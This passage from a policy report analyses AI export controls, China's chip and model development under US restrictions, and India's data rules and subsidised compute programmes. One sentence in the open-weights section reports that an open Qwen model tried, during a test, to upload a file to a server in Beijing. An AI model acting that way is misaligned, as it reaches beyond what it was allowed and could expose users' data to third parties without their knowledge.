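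Formal guarantees of access could reduce the pressure on other countries to duplicate US capabilities. Woodward and Rogoyski want allies to negotiate published criteria for restrictions, advance consultation and exemptions. Stanford's workshop memo suggests that the United States could offer assured access to frontier models in return for safety and security commitments. It also reports doubts that other countries would trust such an offer. Those countries would have more confidence in having something the United States needs, such as India's data or Brazil's energy.

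Unpredictable controls may also help China. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a July 2026 article from the Peterson Institute for International Economics, a Washington think tank, that makes this argument about the June order. Customers who cannot tell when or why they might lose an American model have a reason to choose a Chinese one, especially if they can download its weights. CEPA, another Washington think tank, also expects European and Asian customers to look for steadier suppliers. Neither argument includes figures for how many customers have switched because of the order, and the return of Fable 5 removed the most urgent reason to do so. Chinese supply carries a similar risk, since Beijing could stop its companies from publishing their next models. Customers could keep the weights they had already downloaded, but those models would gradually fall behind newer ones.

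## China: building under chip controls

China is the only country outside the United States with developers near the frontier, and it has faced US chip controls since 2022. It has many such developers despite having only about a tenth of the world's AI computing performance. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three American companies at the frontier (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google) but dozens of Chinese ones with competitive models. The Chinese companies include large technology companies such as Alibaba, start-ups such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, and the food-delivery company Meituan.

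### Data rules

Three laws form the core of China's data rules. The Cybersecurity Law of 2017 requires operators of critical infrastructure, such as banks and power grids, to store personal data and "important data" in China. The Data Security Law of 2021 extends controls on important data to other companies. Data count as important if a leak could harm national security, the economy or public health, and officials specify which data qualify. The Personal Information Protection Law, also from 2021, resembles the GDPR and sets conditions for sending personal data abroad.

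The two 2021 laws also bar companies from giving data stored in China to foreign courts or police without government permission. A company that receives an order for such data under the US CLOUD Act may therefore have to break one country's law to obey the other's.

In March 2024, after complaints from foreign businesses, the government relaxed the rules on transfers:

| Data sent abroad in a calendar year | Main requirement |
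|---|---|
| Ordinary personal data on fewer than 100,000 people | None |
| Ordinary personal data on 100,000 to 1 million people, or sensitive data on fewer than 10,000 | A standard contract or certification |
| Personal data on more people than that, or any important data | A government security assessment |

Companies previously needed a security assessment to send ordinary data on 100,000 people. Operators of critical infrastructure still face stricter rules, but some routine transfers, such as those needed for a hotel booking, are exempt.

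These data localisation rules are hardest on foreign companies that collect data in China and develop their products elsewhere. In January 2025 Elon Musk told investors that Tesla could not take driving videos out of China to train its software, and that US export controls prevented it from training the software in China. Tesla instead used videos of Chinese roads that it found online.

Separate rules from 2023 cover generative AI services for the public in mainland China. Providers must use lawfully obtained training data, respect intellectual property and have consent or another legal basis for using personal data. Under a technical standard, they should reject a data source if more than 5 percent of a sample from it is illegal or harmful, a category that includes banned political content. Services that can influence public opinion also need a security assessment and registration. These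 rules and the blocking of foreign websites leave the consumer market to Chinese companies, although OpenAI and Anthropic also refuse to sell there.

Chinese developers therefore get customers and usage data without competing against the best American models. The laws help them much less with pretraining, which relies mostly on public text. They also have to pay for the filtering, and the transfer rules apply when they take personal data to a rented data centre in Malaysia.

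### Making chips at home

Huawei is the leading Chinese designer of accelerators. Its main model in 2025, the Ascend 910C, combines two processor dies (pieces of silicon) in one package and has about 80 percent of the 16-bit computing speed of an H100. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of them in 2026. Together they would have the computing power of about 480,000 H100s, roughly a third of what is planned for Colossus 2 alone. Huawei may make fewer than it plans. In June 2025 a US Commerce Department official told Congress that the company could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year.

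One bottleneck is manufacturing. The Chinese chipmaker SMIC cannot buy the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits, because the Dutch government does not let ASML sell them to China. SMIC instead prints each fine layer in several passes on older machines. Every extra pass slows production and adds a chance of error, which reduces the number of working chips from each wafer.

Memory may be a tighter limit. Each 910C needs eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which the United States restricted in December 2024. SemiAnalysis estimated in September 2025 that CXMT, China's main memory maker, could produce about 2 million stacks in 2026. That is enough for about 250,000 chips, well short of Huawei's plan, so Huawei would have to use stockpiled foreign memory or find another supplier.

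Huawei also had a stock of foreign-made processors. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reported in March 2025 that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had made more than 2 million Ascend dies for companies acting on Huawei's behalf. That would be enough for a million 910C chips, which use two dies each. Figures for Chinese production therefore overstate what Chinese factories could make without this stock.

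These estimates are more than a year old, and Huawei has since planned newer chips with memory of its own design, but the shortage has continued. Chinese developers who turn to domestic chipmakers "can't get the volume", said Paul Triolo of the consulting firm Albright Stonebridge, quoted in Egypt Independent.

The Chinese government has pushed companies to buy domestic chips. In the summer of 2025 regulators questioned Nvidia about possible back doors in the H20 and discouraged companies from buying it. In September the internet regulator told large technology companies to stop ordering another Nvidia chip designed for China, according to the Financial Times. Reuters reported in November that new data centres with state funding had to use Chinese chips, and that projects less than 30 percent complete had to remove foreign ones.

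Officials have been more flexible when the largest developers needed chips. In January 2026 Reuters reported that the government had approved a first batch of H200 imports for a few companies. The government seems to want to guarantee Huawei a market without crippling China's best AI laboratories, but these aims conflict as long as Huawei cannot meet demand.

### Which chips trained which models

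Most of the evidence on training hardware comes from the developers, who may want to please the government or avoid questions about how they got their chips.

| Model | Training chips | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3, December 2024 | Nvidia H800 | DeepSeek |
| Pangu Ultra MoE, May 2025 | About 6,000 Huawei Ascend chips | Huawei |
| GLM-Image, January 2026 | Huawei Ascend | Zhipu AI, also called Z.ai |
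| LongCat 2.0, June 2026 | Chinese chips only | Gul |

Meituan's LongCat 2.0 is the most important case. By the end of June it was among the three most used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers rent access to models, so it was good enough to attract users outside China. Pangu is a very large language model, but Huawei had a commercial reason to train it on its own chips. GLM-Image, which generates pictures, is a weaker test.

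The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train a new model on Ascend chips at the government's urging, but went back to Nvidia after technical problems. It kept Ascend for inference, which is easier to move to new hardware because it doesn't require thousands of chips to stay synchronised for weeks.

### Kimi K3 and the gap

Before July 2026, most estimates put Chinese models several months behind American ones. Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier of its capabilities index since 2023 had been American, and that Chinese models had trailed by 4 to 14 months, with an average of seven. In April 2026, a US government testing centre put DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

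Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published its weights later that month. K3 was then the largest open-weight model, with 2.8 trillion parameters. It uses only about 104 billion of them for each token because its "mixture of experts" design divides much of the network into 896 parts and sends each token through about 16 of them.

Moonshot AI concedes in its *Kimi K3 Tech Blog* that K3 trails Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall. On a broad index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, K3 scored 57.1, close behind Fable 5 (59.9) and GPT-5.6 Sol (58.9) and ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 (55.7), according to codepointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*. Opus 4.8 was Anthropic's flagship until June. K3 also beat both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in a test of website coding, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Analysts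 quoted in Shen's *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (2026) thought K3 could narrow the gap to weeks. The joint British and American test found a much wider gap in hacking ability.

Kimi K3.1 Pro, released on 23 October, shows how the gap changed after that. Franzen's *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (2026) describes it as K3 with further training, and it ranked above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the Artificial Analysis index at launch. By early December, however, it was 11 to 12 points behind the leading closed models, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). This gap can't be compared directly with K3's 2.8-point gap in July because the index must have become harder. K3.1 Pro scores only 46 to 47, far less than the older K3 did.

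K3.1 Pro is still very good at some tasks. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests coding and other command-line work, it scored 67.2 percent, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 at 59.6 percent. *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026) reports that Alibaba's Qwen4-Max, released in November, scored 48.5 percent on the same test but slightly beat Opus 5.5 on another coding test.

IT之家 reported that no Chinese model ranked in the overall top 20 on Arena, a website where people vote between two anonymous answers, in the week of 16 to 22 November. The highest-ranked Chinese model, K3, was 22nd with 1,488 points, 39 behind the leader, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. On this type of scale, a 39-point gap means that voters would prefer the leader's answer about 56 percent of the time, a difference many users would hardly notice.

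Percentage gaps are less useful. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the difference between the two countries' best models at around 3 percent in October. Adding 1,000 points to every Arena score would cut K3's gap to the leader from 2.6 percent to 1.5 percent without changing any votes.

Most of these results fit a gap of roughly three to eight months between Chinese and American models, smaller in coding and larger in hacking. The gap shrinks when a major Chinese model is released and grows again when American companies respond. It may soon widen. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned in late November of a gap of up to nine months, and EconoTimes reported that US limits on compute could delay Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.5, from November into 2027.

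### How Chinese developers kept up

Moonshot credits efficiency, saying that K3's design and training methods are about 2.5 times as efficient as those of K2, its 2025 model. If so, K3 needed about 40 percent of the compute that K2's methods would have needed to reach the same level.

There is good evidence that scarcity caused some of these savings. To make up for the H800's slower connections, DeepSeek's engineers assigned 20 of the 132 processing units in each chip to manage communication, so the rest did not have to wait. But scarcity is not the only reason labs become more efficient. Anthropic, which has far more chips, also attributes much of its progress to better algorithms.

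Even a very large Chinese model may not need an extraordinary number of chips. If Moonshot trained K3 on 40 trillion tokens, which is only an assumption, the rule of thumb gives:

6 × 104 × 10⁹ × 40 × 10¹² ≈ 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations

About 10,000 H100s, running at 40 percent of their peak, could do this in ten weeks. A company could assemble that many from stockpiles or rent them abroad. High-Flyer, the hedge fund that founded DeepSeek, had about 10,000 Nvidia A100s before the controls began, and Chinese companies could legally buy H800s until late 2023. Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly trained models in South-East Asian data centres. Smuggling may have supplied more chips.

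The most contested explanation is distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Anthropic says Chinese laboratories have stayed close by exploiting gaps in the export controls and copying from American models on a large scale. Anthropic has an interest in this claim because it competes with these companies and favours tighter controls. The White House science office has made a similar accusation, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*.

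In February 2026 Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. If each exchange contained 2,000 tokens, the total would be about 32 billion tokens, less than a thousandth of a 40-trillion-token training run. Distillation on this scale cannot replace pretraining, but it could save a great deal of work later in training, when a developer needs good examples of reasoning and tool use.

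Distillation would also leave gaps where American models refuse to answer. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests these gaps may explain why K3 is so much weaker at writing software exploits than at ordinary work. Moonshot may instead have put less effort into that skill.

No public evidence shows how much each factor contributed. But efficiency and access to foreign chips probably matter more than distillation, because a laboratory needs both before it has a large model that can learn from Claude's answers.

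### Why Chinese companies publish weights

By July 2026, only two open-weight models, K3 and Z.ai's GLM-5.2, had scored above 50 on the Artificial Analysis index, according to Counterpoint Research. The best open-weight model from outside China, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, scored 38.

Publishing weights helps a Chinese company reach foreign customers who would not send data to a Chinese server or who fear that a government might cut them off. It also reduces the company's need for chips, since customers or other cloud providers run the model on theirs. This mattered for Moonshot, which had to stop taking new subscribers soon after K3's release because it lacked compute, according to genaiassembling's *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*. Publishing also brings attention in a crowded market and improvements from outside developers.

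State policy encourages the practice. *Two Loops* (2026), a paper for the USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress on China, describes a Chinese strategy of open development and rapid use across the economy, and contrasts it with the American focus on compute-intensive frontier models. Cheap open models suit a government that wants AI in factories and hospitals soon.

Foreign companies build on these models. Airbnb uses Alibaba's Qwen for customer service, and the American coding company Cursor built its Composer 2 model on an earlier version of Kimi. Singapore's SEA-LION also has versions based on Qwen. Gul reports that models from Xiaomi, the Chinese phone maker, accounted for nearly a fifth of all tokens on OpenRouter within a year of their launch. OpenRouter's customers are mostly software developers who can switch models easily, so its figures probably overstate the Chinese share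 of the wider market.

Running open-weight models can still require expensive hardware. Even at 4 bits per parameter, K3's weights fill about 1.4 terabytes, more than the memory of a server with eight H200s. Some security concerns also remain. Stan reports that in October 2026 the Canadian developer Cohere said an open Qwen model had tried to upload a file to a server in Beijing during a test.

Commercial pressure is the most likely reason for Chinese developers to stop publishing their models' weights. Published weights let competitors offer the same model for less, and a company that can charge nearly American prices has more to lose from this. Moonshot charges $15 per million output tokens for K3, compared with $4 for its predecessor. Artificial Analysis (2026) put the average cost of a task at $0.94 with K3 and $1.04 with GPT-5.6 Sol. Moonshot published K3's weights under a more restrictive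 licence than much of its supporting code, according to *Kimi K3*, an inventory of the release. Alibaba published the weights of earlier Qwen flagships but kept those of Qwen4-Max closed.

Investors may also push DeepSeek to hold weights back. Peng (2026) reports in *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split* that the company was raising at least $12 billion in October 2026. Its new shareholders will presumably want a return. Safety could be another reason. EconoTimes describes a document attributed to DeepSeek that would sort new models into three tiers by comparing them with the strongest open-weight model and the global frontier. The first tier would allow publication under certain conditions.

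US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent supports open models but has threatened sanctions on Chinese companies that illicitly train on American models' outputs, according to Observatorio Global UDLAP's *US-Chinese AI model*. Sanctions could make American companies afraid to use the Chinese companies' models.

### Beijing's own restrictions

China has its own export controls, and the strongest are on rare earths. These metals go into the magnets of precision motors, including those in chipmaking machines, and China refines about 90 percent of the world's supply. In April 2025, during a tariff dispute with the United States, China began requiring export licences for seven rare earths and for magnets that contain them.

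In October 2025 China announced a much broader system. Foreign companies would have needed a Chinese licence to export certain products made outside China if Chinese rare earths accounted for at least 0.1 percent of the products' value. Officials would have decided case by case on applications involving advanced chips or AI with military potential. The system resembled the American foreign direct product rule. After Presidents Trump and Xi met at the end of October, China suspended the system for a year, and the United States suspended a rule that would have extended its trade blacklist to subsidiaries of listed companies. China kept its licence requirements from April.

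Rare earth controls let China retaliate economically against new American restrictions, and that threat may have discouraged some of them. The controls do not give China better chips, and using them too often would make them less effective, because buyers would then pay for mines and refineries elsewhere.

The Chinese government also restricts the sale of AI companies. Manus, a developer of AI agents, began in China and moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025. That December Meta agreed to buy it for a reported $2 billion or more. China's commerce ministry announced a review of whether the deal complied with Chinese rules on technology exports and foreign investment, and in April 2026 the government prohibited the purchase. Manus separated from Meta and, according to Peng, later raised $500 million.

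The decision showed Chinese founders that moving a company to Singapore does not free it from Chinese control. That may keep some engineers and technology in China, but it could also persuade ambitious founders to start their companies abroad. American investors also have more reason to avoid Chinese founders, because Beijing may block a future sale of their companies.

### Do the controls hold China back?

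Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations argues that DeepSeek V4 shows the American lead is holding and the export controls are working. Complaints from Chinese developers support his claim about the controls. Justin Lin of Alibaba said in January 2026 that American companies were putting massive compute into next-generation research, while Chinese ones were "relatively stretched thin", according to Egypt Independent. Moonshot trained K3 but could not serve everyone who wanted to pay for it. The controls therefore seem to limit experiments and inference more than any single training run.

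Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* attributes Chinese laboratories' shortage of compute to limited capital as well as export controls. Alibaba plans to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, about what OpenAI expected to spend on compute in 2026 alone. Without the controls, Chinese companies would have bought more and better chips, but probably not as many as their American competitors.

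Critics reply that the controls are creating the rival industry they were meant to prevent. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in October 2025 that the company's share of China's market for advanced AI chips had fallen from 95 percent to zero. Huawei and its competitors gained customers who would otherwise have chosen Nvidia, and those customers are now adapting their software to Chinese chips. LongCat 2.0 suggests that this work is succeeding.

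The controls are only partly responsible for this. China was subsidising its chip industry long before 2022, and its officials have steered buyers away from Nvidia. Extra demand also does little to raise output in the short run, because Chinese factories cannot make enough chips for their existing customers. They are short of chipmaking machines and memory, and US and Dutch controls restrict both. But higher sales pay for research and new factories, so the critics' argument is stronger over five or ten years.

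If the world's stock of AI compute continues to grow about 3.3-fold a year, China's stock must grow just as fast to keep its share at a tenth. Domestic factories are unlikely to make enough chips for that soon, so China's share will probably fall unless it can import or rent more American chips.

The strongest evidence for a second supply chain would be a model near the frontier trained on processors and memory made in China. LongCat 2.0 comes closest, but a Chinese-branded chip may still contain a Taiwanese die or South Korean memory from before the controls. As those stocks run out, it will become clearer how much China can produce without them.

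## India: data rules and subsidised compute

India has no developer near the frontier, but it has about 1.4 billion people, many software engineers and a government that wants domestic AI. The government has pursued this through both data localisation and public compute. Since 2018 it has dropped most of a plan to keep personal data in the country and increased its spending on computing power.

### Payment data

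On 6 April 2018 the Reserve Bank of India (RBI), the central bank, gave payment companies six months to store all their Indian payment data only in India. The RBI wanted "unfettered supervisory access" to the data, according to *RBI Clarification on the circular on storage of payment system data* (2019), a note by the law firm AZB & Partners. The order applies to banks, card networks, payment gateways and their contractors. It covers customers' names and account details, passwords and the record of each transaction.

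Companies may still process payments abroad, but *Storage of Payment System Data*, an FAQ from the Reserve Bank of India, says they must delete the foreign copy within one business day or 24 hours, whichever comes first. For cross-border payments, they may keep a copy of the Indian part of the data abroad.

The RBI has enforced the order against large foreign companies. In July 2021 it barred Mastercard from taking on new Indian customers because the company had not complied, and it lifted the ban about 11 months later.

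The order does not mention AI, but it affects where some models are trained. A card company cannot build up records of domestic Indian payments outside the country, so in practice it has to train fraud-detection models on those records in India. These models are small enough to train on a few servers.

### The retreat from strict localisation

The rules for other personal data became looser with almost every draft:

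| Year | Text | Sending personal data abroad |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Draft by an expert committee | Allowed if a copy stays in India, but "critical" data cannot leave |
| 2019 | Government bill | Free for ordinary data. Sensitive data, such as health records, can leave under conditions if they also stay in India. Critical data cannot leave, with narrow exceptions |
| 2022 | New draft, after the government withdrew the bill | Allowed only to countries the government approves |
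| 2023 | Digital Personal Data Protection Act | Allowed to any country the government has not restricted |

American technology companies and many Indian start-ups had objected to the strict versions. The 2023 Act leaves stricter sector-specific rules in place, so the RBI's order still applies.

The government published the detailed rules under the Act on 13 November 2025. The provisions on definitions and the new Data Protection Board took effect at once, according to the Indian legal news site Bar and Bench. Those on consent managers, services through which people give and withdraw consent, start after a year. Most duties start after 18 months, on 13 May 2027 (Sharma, *The $1 trillion digital ambition hits its regulatory clock*). The rules on transfers abroad are not yet in force, but companies are already rewriting contracts to comply with them, according to Dhumal's *The DPDP cross-border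 transfer rules aren't live yet*.

The 2025 rules bring back some localisation. The government can specify types of personal data that "significant data fiduciaries" must keep in India, as CNBC-TV18's *Government notifies DPDP rules, sets 18-month roadmap for data protection regime* (2025) reports. These are companies that the government selects for the amount and sensitivity of the data they handle. India Briefing's *Digital Personal Data Protection (DPDP) Rules 2025 Notified* says the government had not yet named the types of data.

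The Act will affect what developers can train on more than where they train. They will generally need consent to use personal data, and this applies to developers abroad if they offer goods or services to people in India. The Act exempts some research, as well as personal data that people have made public themselves. A developer could therefore use a blogger's posts about her own life without consent, but this exemption would not cover what a neighbour wrote about her. These rules do not require anyone to pretrain a model in India, but if the government put health records or chatbot conversations on its list, large companies would have to fine-tune on those data in India.

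### How the IndiaAI Mission buys computing time

The Indian cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024 with a budget of 103.72 billion rupees (10,372 crore) over five years. That is about $1.2 billion at the exchange rate in *Sovereign AI* (Singh and Sengupta, 2025), a paper by two researchers at the consultancy Accenture. Anthropic spent that much on compute and infrastructure every 11 days in the third quarter of 2026.

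Companies, rather than the government, buy most of the chips and run them in their own data centres. They first bid a price per hour for each type of accelerator, and the lowest bid sets the rate at which the others can join. The winners rent the chips to users whom the government has approved, and the government pays part of the bill.

After three rounds of bidding, the lowest price for a GPU averaged about 115 rupees ($1.31) an hour, and the price for an H100 was about 140 rupees ($1.60) an hour, according to Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026). Users pay about 65 rupees (74 cents) an hour, according to Sahdev's *Why India's AI mission is funding the wrong half* (2026). The government therefore pays an average of about 50 rupees for each hour of use.

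In the first round, ten companies agreed to supply 18,693 accelerators, including 12,896 H100s and 1,480 H200s. The winners so far include Jio Platforms, Tata Communications and the data centre company Yotta. Joshi (2026) reports in *Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI*, an essay for the Carnegie Endowment, that the total had reached 38,000 by early 2026, all from American suppliers. That total mixes powerful chips with much weaker ones, and it counts chips that companies have "onboarded", not those running on a given day.

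In February 2026 the IT minister promised another 20,000 accelerators. In August Sahdev still put the total at just over 38,000, and the round under way in October was for 10,000.

India's other public systems add little compute. Prokerala's *India's supercomputing capabilities expanding to support AI, weather forecasting, scientific research* (2026) reports that the older National Supercomputing Mission has 40 machines with a combined speed of 68 petaflops. About a thousand H100s would match that speed in the 64-bit arithmetic that scientists usually use. The government has also ordered an AI system of about 1.1 exaflops for a state data centre in Delhi, which is equivalent to roughly another thousand H100s if the figure refers to 16-bit arithmetic.

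### Who got the chips

In August 2026 the government told parliament that it had approved 9.3 million GPU-hours of subsidised compute for 237 projects, according to ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026). The average project received about 39,000 hours, enough to run one eight-chip server for nearly seven months. The total is enough for about three training runs the size of DeepSeek V3's.

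If the 38,000 accelerators ran constantly, they would use up those 9.3 million hours in ten days. However, the 9.3 million figure probably leaves out the largest model developers. In 2025 the government allocated 4,096 H100s to Sarvam, a start-up in Bengaluru, and running those chips alone for six months would use about 18 million hours.

A senior official told Business Standard that "there is not enough uptake of GPUs in India right now." In the new round, the government will buy five years of computing time on the 10,000 accelerators in advance and allocate it as people apply. It will also let the winning bidders sell compute to customers anywhere in the world at higher commercial prices.

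This guarantee moves the risk of idle chips from the companies to the state. At 115 rupees an hour, five years on 10,000 accelerators would cost about 5,000 crore rupees, nearly half of the Mission's original budget, before deducting what users pay back. A guaranteed buyer should make it easier for the companies to raise money, but it doesn't create demand.

The government has also selected 20 proposals for Indian models, 12 of them for large multimodal models, which handle images or sound as well as text, and eight for small language models. The developers keep the intellectual property, but Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam* reports that the government will receive 1 to 2 percent of Sarvam in return for the subsidised compute. Investors valued the company at $1.5 billion in April 2026, which would make the stake worth $15 million to $30 million.

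### Sarvam and BharatGen

The two best-known recipients launched models at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. Sarvam presented models with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters. BharatGen, a publicly funded group of universities led by the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay, presented Param2, which has 17 billion. The government has promised BharatGen about 1,000 crore rupees, a tenth of the Mission's budget, partly to work towards a trillion-parameter model.

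All three are mixture-of-experts models. By Sarvam's account, its larger model uses about 10 billion parameters for each token and trained on 12 trillion tokens. The rule of thumb gives:

6 × 10 × 10⁹ × 12 × 10¹² ≈ 7 × 10²³ operations

This is about 1/140 of 10²⁶ and about 1/35 of the previous section's estimate for Kimi K3. The smaller Sarvam model, with about 2.4 billion active parameters and 16 trillion tokens, needed about 2 × 10²³. Param2 has about the same number of active parameters, so its pretraining would have needed about as much compute if it used a similar amount of text.

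Sarvam's 4,096 H100s could complete the larger run in about five days at 40 percent of their peak speed. The real run probably took longer, since mixture-of-experts models are harder to train efficiently. Still, Sarvam could have used most of its six months for experiments, reinforcement learning and other models.

At the launch, Sarvam's co-founder Pratyush Kumar said the 105-billion-parameter model beat DeepSeek's R1 on many tests. R1 has more than 600 billion parameters, so this is a good result for a much smaller model. But R1 came out in January 2025, so the result also suggests that Sarvam was about a year behind the best Chinese open-weight models, on tests the company chose itself. CNAS's *Sovereign AI’s Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) finds that all the national models trained from scratch, in India and elsewhere, are far behind the frontier.

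Sarvam has a better case in Indian languages. A tokeniser splits text into tokens, and one designed mainly for English often breaks a Hindi or Tamil word into many of them. For an earlier model, Sarvam reported that its tokeniser needed 1.4 to 2.1 tokens per word in Indian languages, compared with 4 to 8 for other multilingual models. Inference costs depend on the number of tokens, so a company using Sarvam's tokeniser can answer a question in Tamil for perhaps a third of what it would cost with another model of the same size. Joshi reports that public services already use Sarvam's models in education and health care, for example to let rural patients consult doctors through WhatsApp.

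### Why Sarvam sells Chinese models

In November 2026 Sarvam launched Token Factory, a service that rents out access to AI models on servers in India. It offers Sarvam's own model and open-weight models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Sarvam Sells Access To Chinese AI Models; Triggers Online Backlash* (2026). In the same week, Sarvam co-founder Vivek Raghavan warned that dependence on foreign models could make India a digital colony, according to Business Standard's *Foreign AI models can turn India into a digital colony* (2026).

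Critics asked whether Sarvam had used public support to build a business on Chinese technology. The government denied any misuse and said it had supported the development of Indian models and that the commercial service was separate. Sarvam said the service ran on GPUs it had bought with private money, according to *सर्वम एआई पर चीनी मॉडल का विवाद* (2026) in the Hindi newspaper Amar Ujala.

Token Factory gives Indian users considerable technical control, because both their data and the models' weights are on servers in India. India's IT minister proposed hosting DeepSeek on Indian servers for the same reason in January 2025. But Sarvam still depends on Chinese companies for newer models, and the launch suggests that its own model is not good enough for many of the customers it wants.

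In *India Wants AI Champions, Where is Its AI Industry?*, Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan blame government policy more than Sarvam. They argue that India has backed a few selected companies without building the wider industry those companies need. A developer that cannot earn enough from its own model will look for revenue elsewhere, and renting out popular models is an obvious source.

### Private data centres and the tax holiday

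Private companies have promised far more than the IndiaAI Mission's budget. In October 2025 Google announced $15 billion over five years for an AI hub in Visakhapatnam, on the east coast, with the Indian companies Adani and Airtel as partners. That is nearly 13 times the Mission's budget. Microsoft promised $17.5 billion in December 2025. At the February summit, Reliance spoke of investing $110 billion over seven years and Adani $100 billion by 2035. These are all plans, and the largest include power plants as well as computers.

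The government's 2026 budget offered foreign cloud companies a tax holiday until 2047 on what they earn from foreign customers through data centres in India. They must serve Indian customers through an Indian reseller, which pays tax as usual. An Indian company must own the data centre, but it can be a subsidiary of the foreign cloud company. If it is, the tax authorities will accept a reported profit of 15 percent of the subsidiary's costs. A subsidiary with costs of $100 million a year would declare a profit of $15 million and pay nearly $4 million in tax at a rate of about 25 percent.

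The tax holiday rewards companies for serving foreign customers from India. India's localisation rules have little effect on that business because they mainly cover data about people in India. The biggest data-centre announcements came after the government gave up strict localisation. Rules on payment data and a huge home market give companies reasons to keep some servers in India, but tax breaks and cheap land and power probably explain more of the planned capacity.

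### Who controls the UAE-financed supercomputer

Also in February 2026, the Emirati technology group G42 agreed to build an 8-exaflop supercomputer in India with an Abu Dhabi university and the American chip company Cerebras. The Indian and Emirati governments formalised the deal in May. According to Joshi, the UAE will pay for the machine, the chips will be American, and India's data rules will apply, so the data must stay in the country.

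Cerebras has built a system with the same advertised speed from 64 of its machines, each with a processor the size of a dinner plate. If that speed is for 16-bit calculations, the supercomputer would match at most about 8,000 H100s. It would be a useful addition to India's public compute, but far smaller than Colossus was in March 2025.

Joshi presents the deal as an example of "managed interdependence", in which a country spreads its dependence across several foreign suppliers and keeps control of what matters most. She also reports that G42 plans to build, own and operate a worldwide network of facilities for governments, with India as the first customer. If G42 owns and operates the Indian machine, an Emirati company will run the computer day to day, but Indian law will govern where the data stay.

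| Project | Who runs it | Who uses it | Foreign governments with a hold on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| IndiaAI Mission | Indian companies | Approved Indian projects and, increasingly, commercial customers | United States, through chip supply |
| Google's hub in Visakhapatnam | Google, with Indian partners | Google and its customers | United States, through chip supply and claims on data |
| G42 supercomputer | G42, on the terms Joshi reports | Indian researchers, companies and public bodies | UAE, through the operator, and United States, through chip supply |

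Singh and Sengupta also distinguish between keeping data in a country and controlling the systems that process them. Of the three, the IndiaAI Mission gives India the most control over those systems, since the operators are Indian and the government chooses who gets the subsidised hours, but India still cannot replace the chips without American permission.

### India and US chip rules

In January 2025 the AI Diffusion Rule put India in its middle tier. If the Mission's 38,000 accelerators had all been H100s, they would have used three quarters of the standard national cap and left little for companies such as Reliance. American cloud companies could have imported more chips under their own approvals, so the rule would have pushed India towards foreign operators.

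The Trump administration dropped the rule before the caps took effect. In February 2026 India joined Pax Silica, the American-led chip alliance, and India and the United States promised more trade in GPUs in a joint statement. In November 2026 BIS left India off its list of five countries with a high risk of diversion. An Indian company can therefore buy advanced chips for Indian customers without the licence that a Malaysian or Brazilian company needs.

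Given India's record, this may not last. In October 2024 Bloomberg reported that an Indian pharmaceutical company had shipped 1,111 high-end Dell servers to Russia in five months. At eight accelerators each, the servers would have held nearly 9,000. The US Commerce Secretary can add India to the list at any time, and Chinese customers or smugglers who lose their suppliers in Malaysia may look for new ones in India.

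The remote access rule already applies to Indian data centres, so it affects the plan to sell the Mission's spare compute abroad. The plan is much safer if Indian operators check who owns their customers before signing contracts.

India is just as exposed when it uses American models. The June 2026 order made no exception for Indian users of Claude Fable 5, and a licence-free supply of chips would not have helped them.

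### A sensible focus, or too thin?

Supporters of India's approach say it suits a country with a limited budget and a hundred languages. India cannot outspend Anthropic, but it can make AI cheaper and better for people whom American companies serve badly. Joshi thinks full independence is unrealistic for middle powers and that India is right to build particular strengths. CNAS counts 11 government-backed AI projects in India, more than in any other country, and names India as one of the few places with working programmes for compute, models and data.

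Sahdev argues that the Mission should put data before compute, which takes more than 40 percent of its budget. His reasons are that compute becomes cheaper every year without India's help, that a chip loses most of its value within a few years, and that foreign companies have little reason to collect speech and text in India's smaller languages.

Singh and Sengupta's mathematical model gives this argument a more exact form. In their model, a country's control over its own AI models depends partly on direct spending on models and partly on a bonus:

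bonus = θ × data × compute

Data and compute are each scored from 0 to 1, and θ measures how much they reinforce each other. With θ at 0.5, a country that scores 0.2 for data and 0.8 for compute gets a bonus of 0.08, while a country with the same total split evenly gets 0.125. The authors conclude that India should invest in data and compute together, because its control over models is weaker than its position in either. The formula assumes this reinforcement and is not a test of it, but the Mission's unused GPUs are consistent with the idea.

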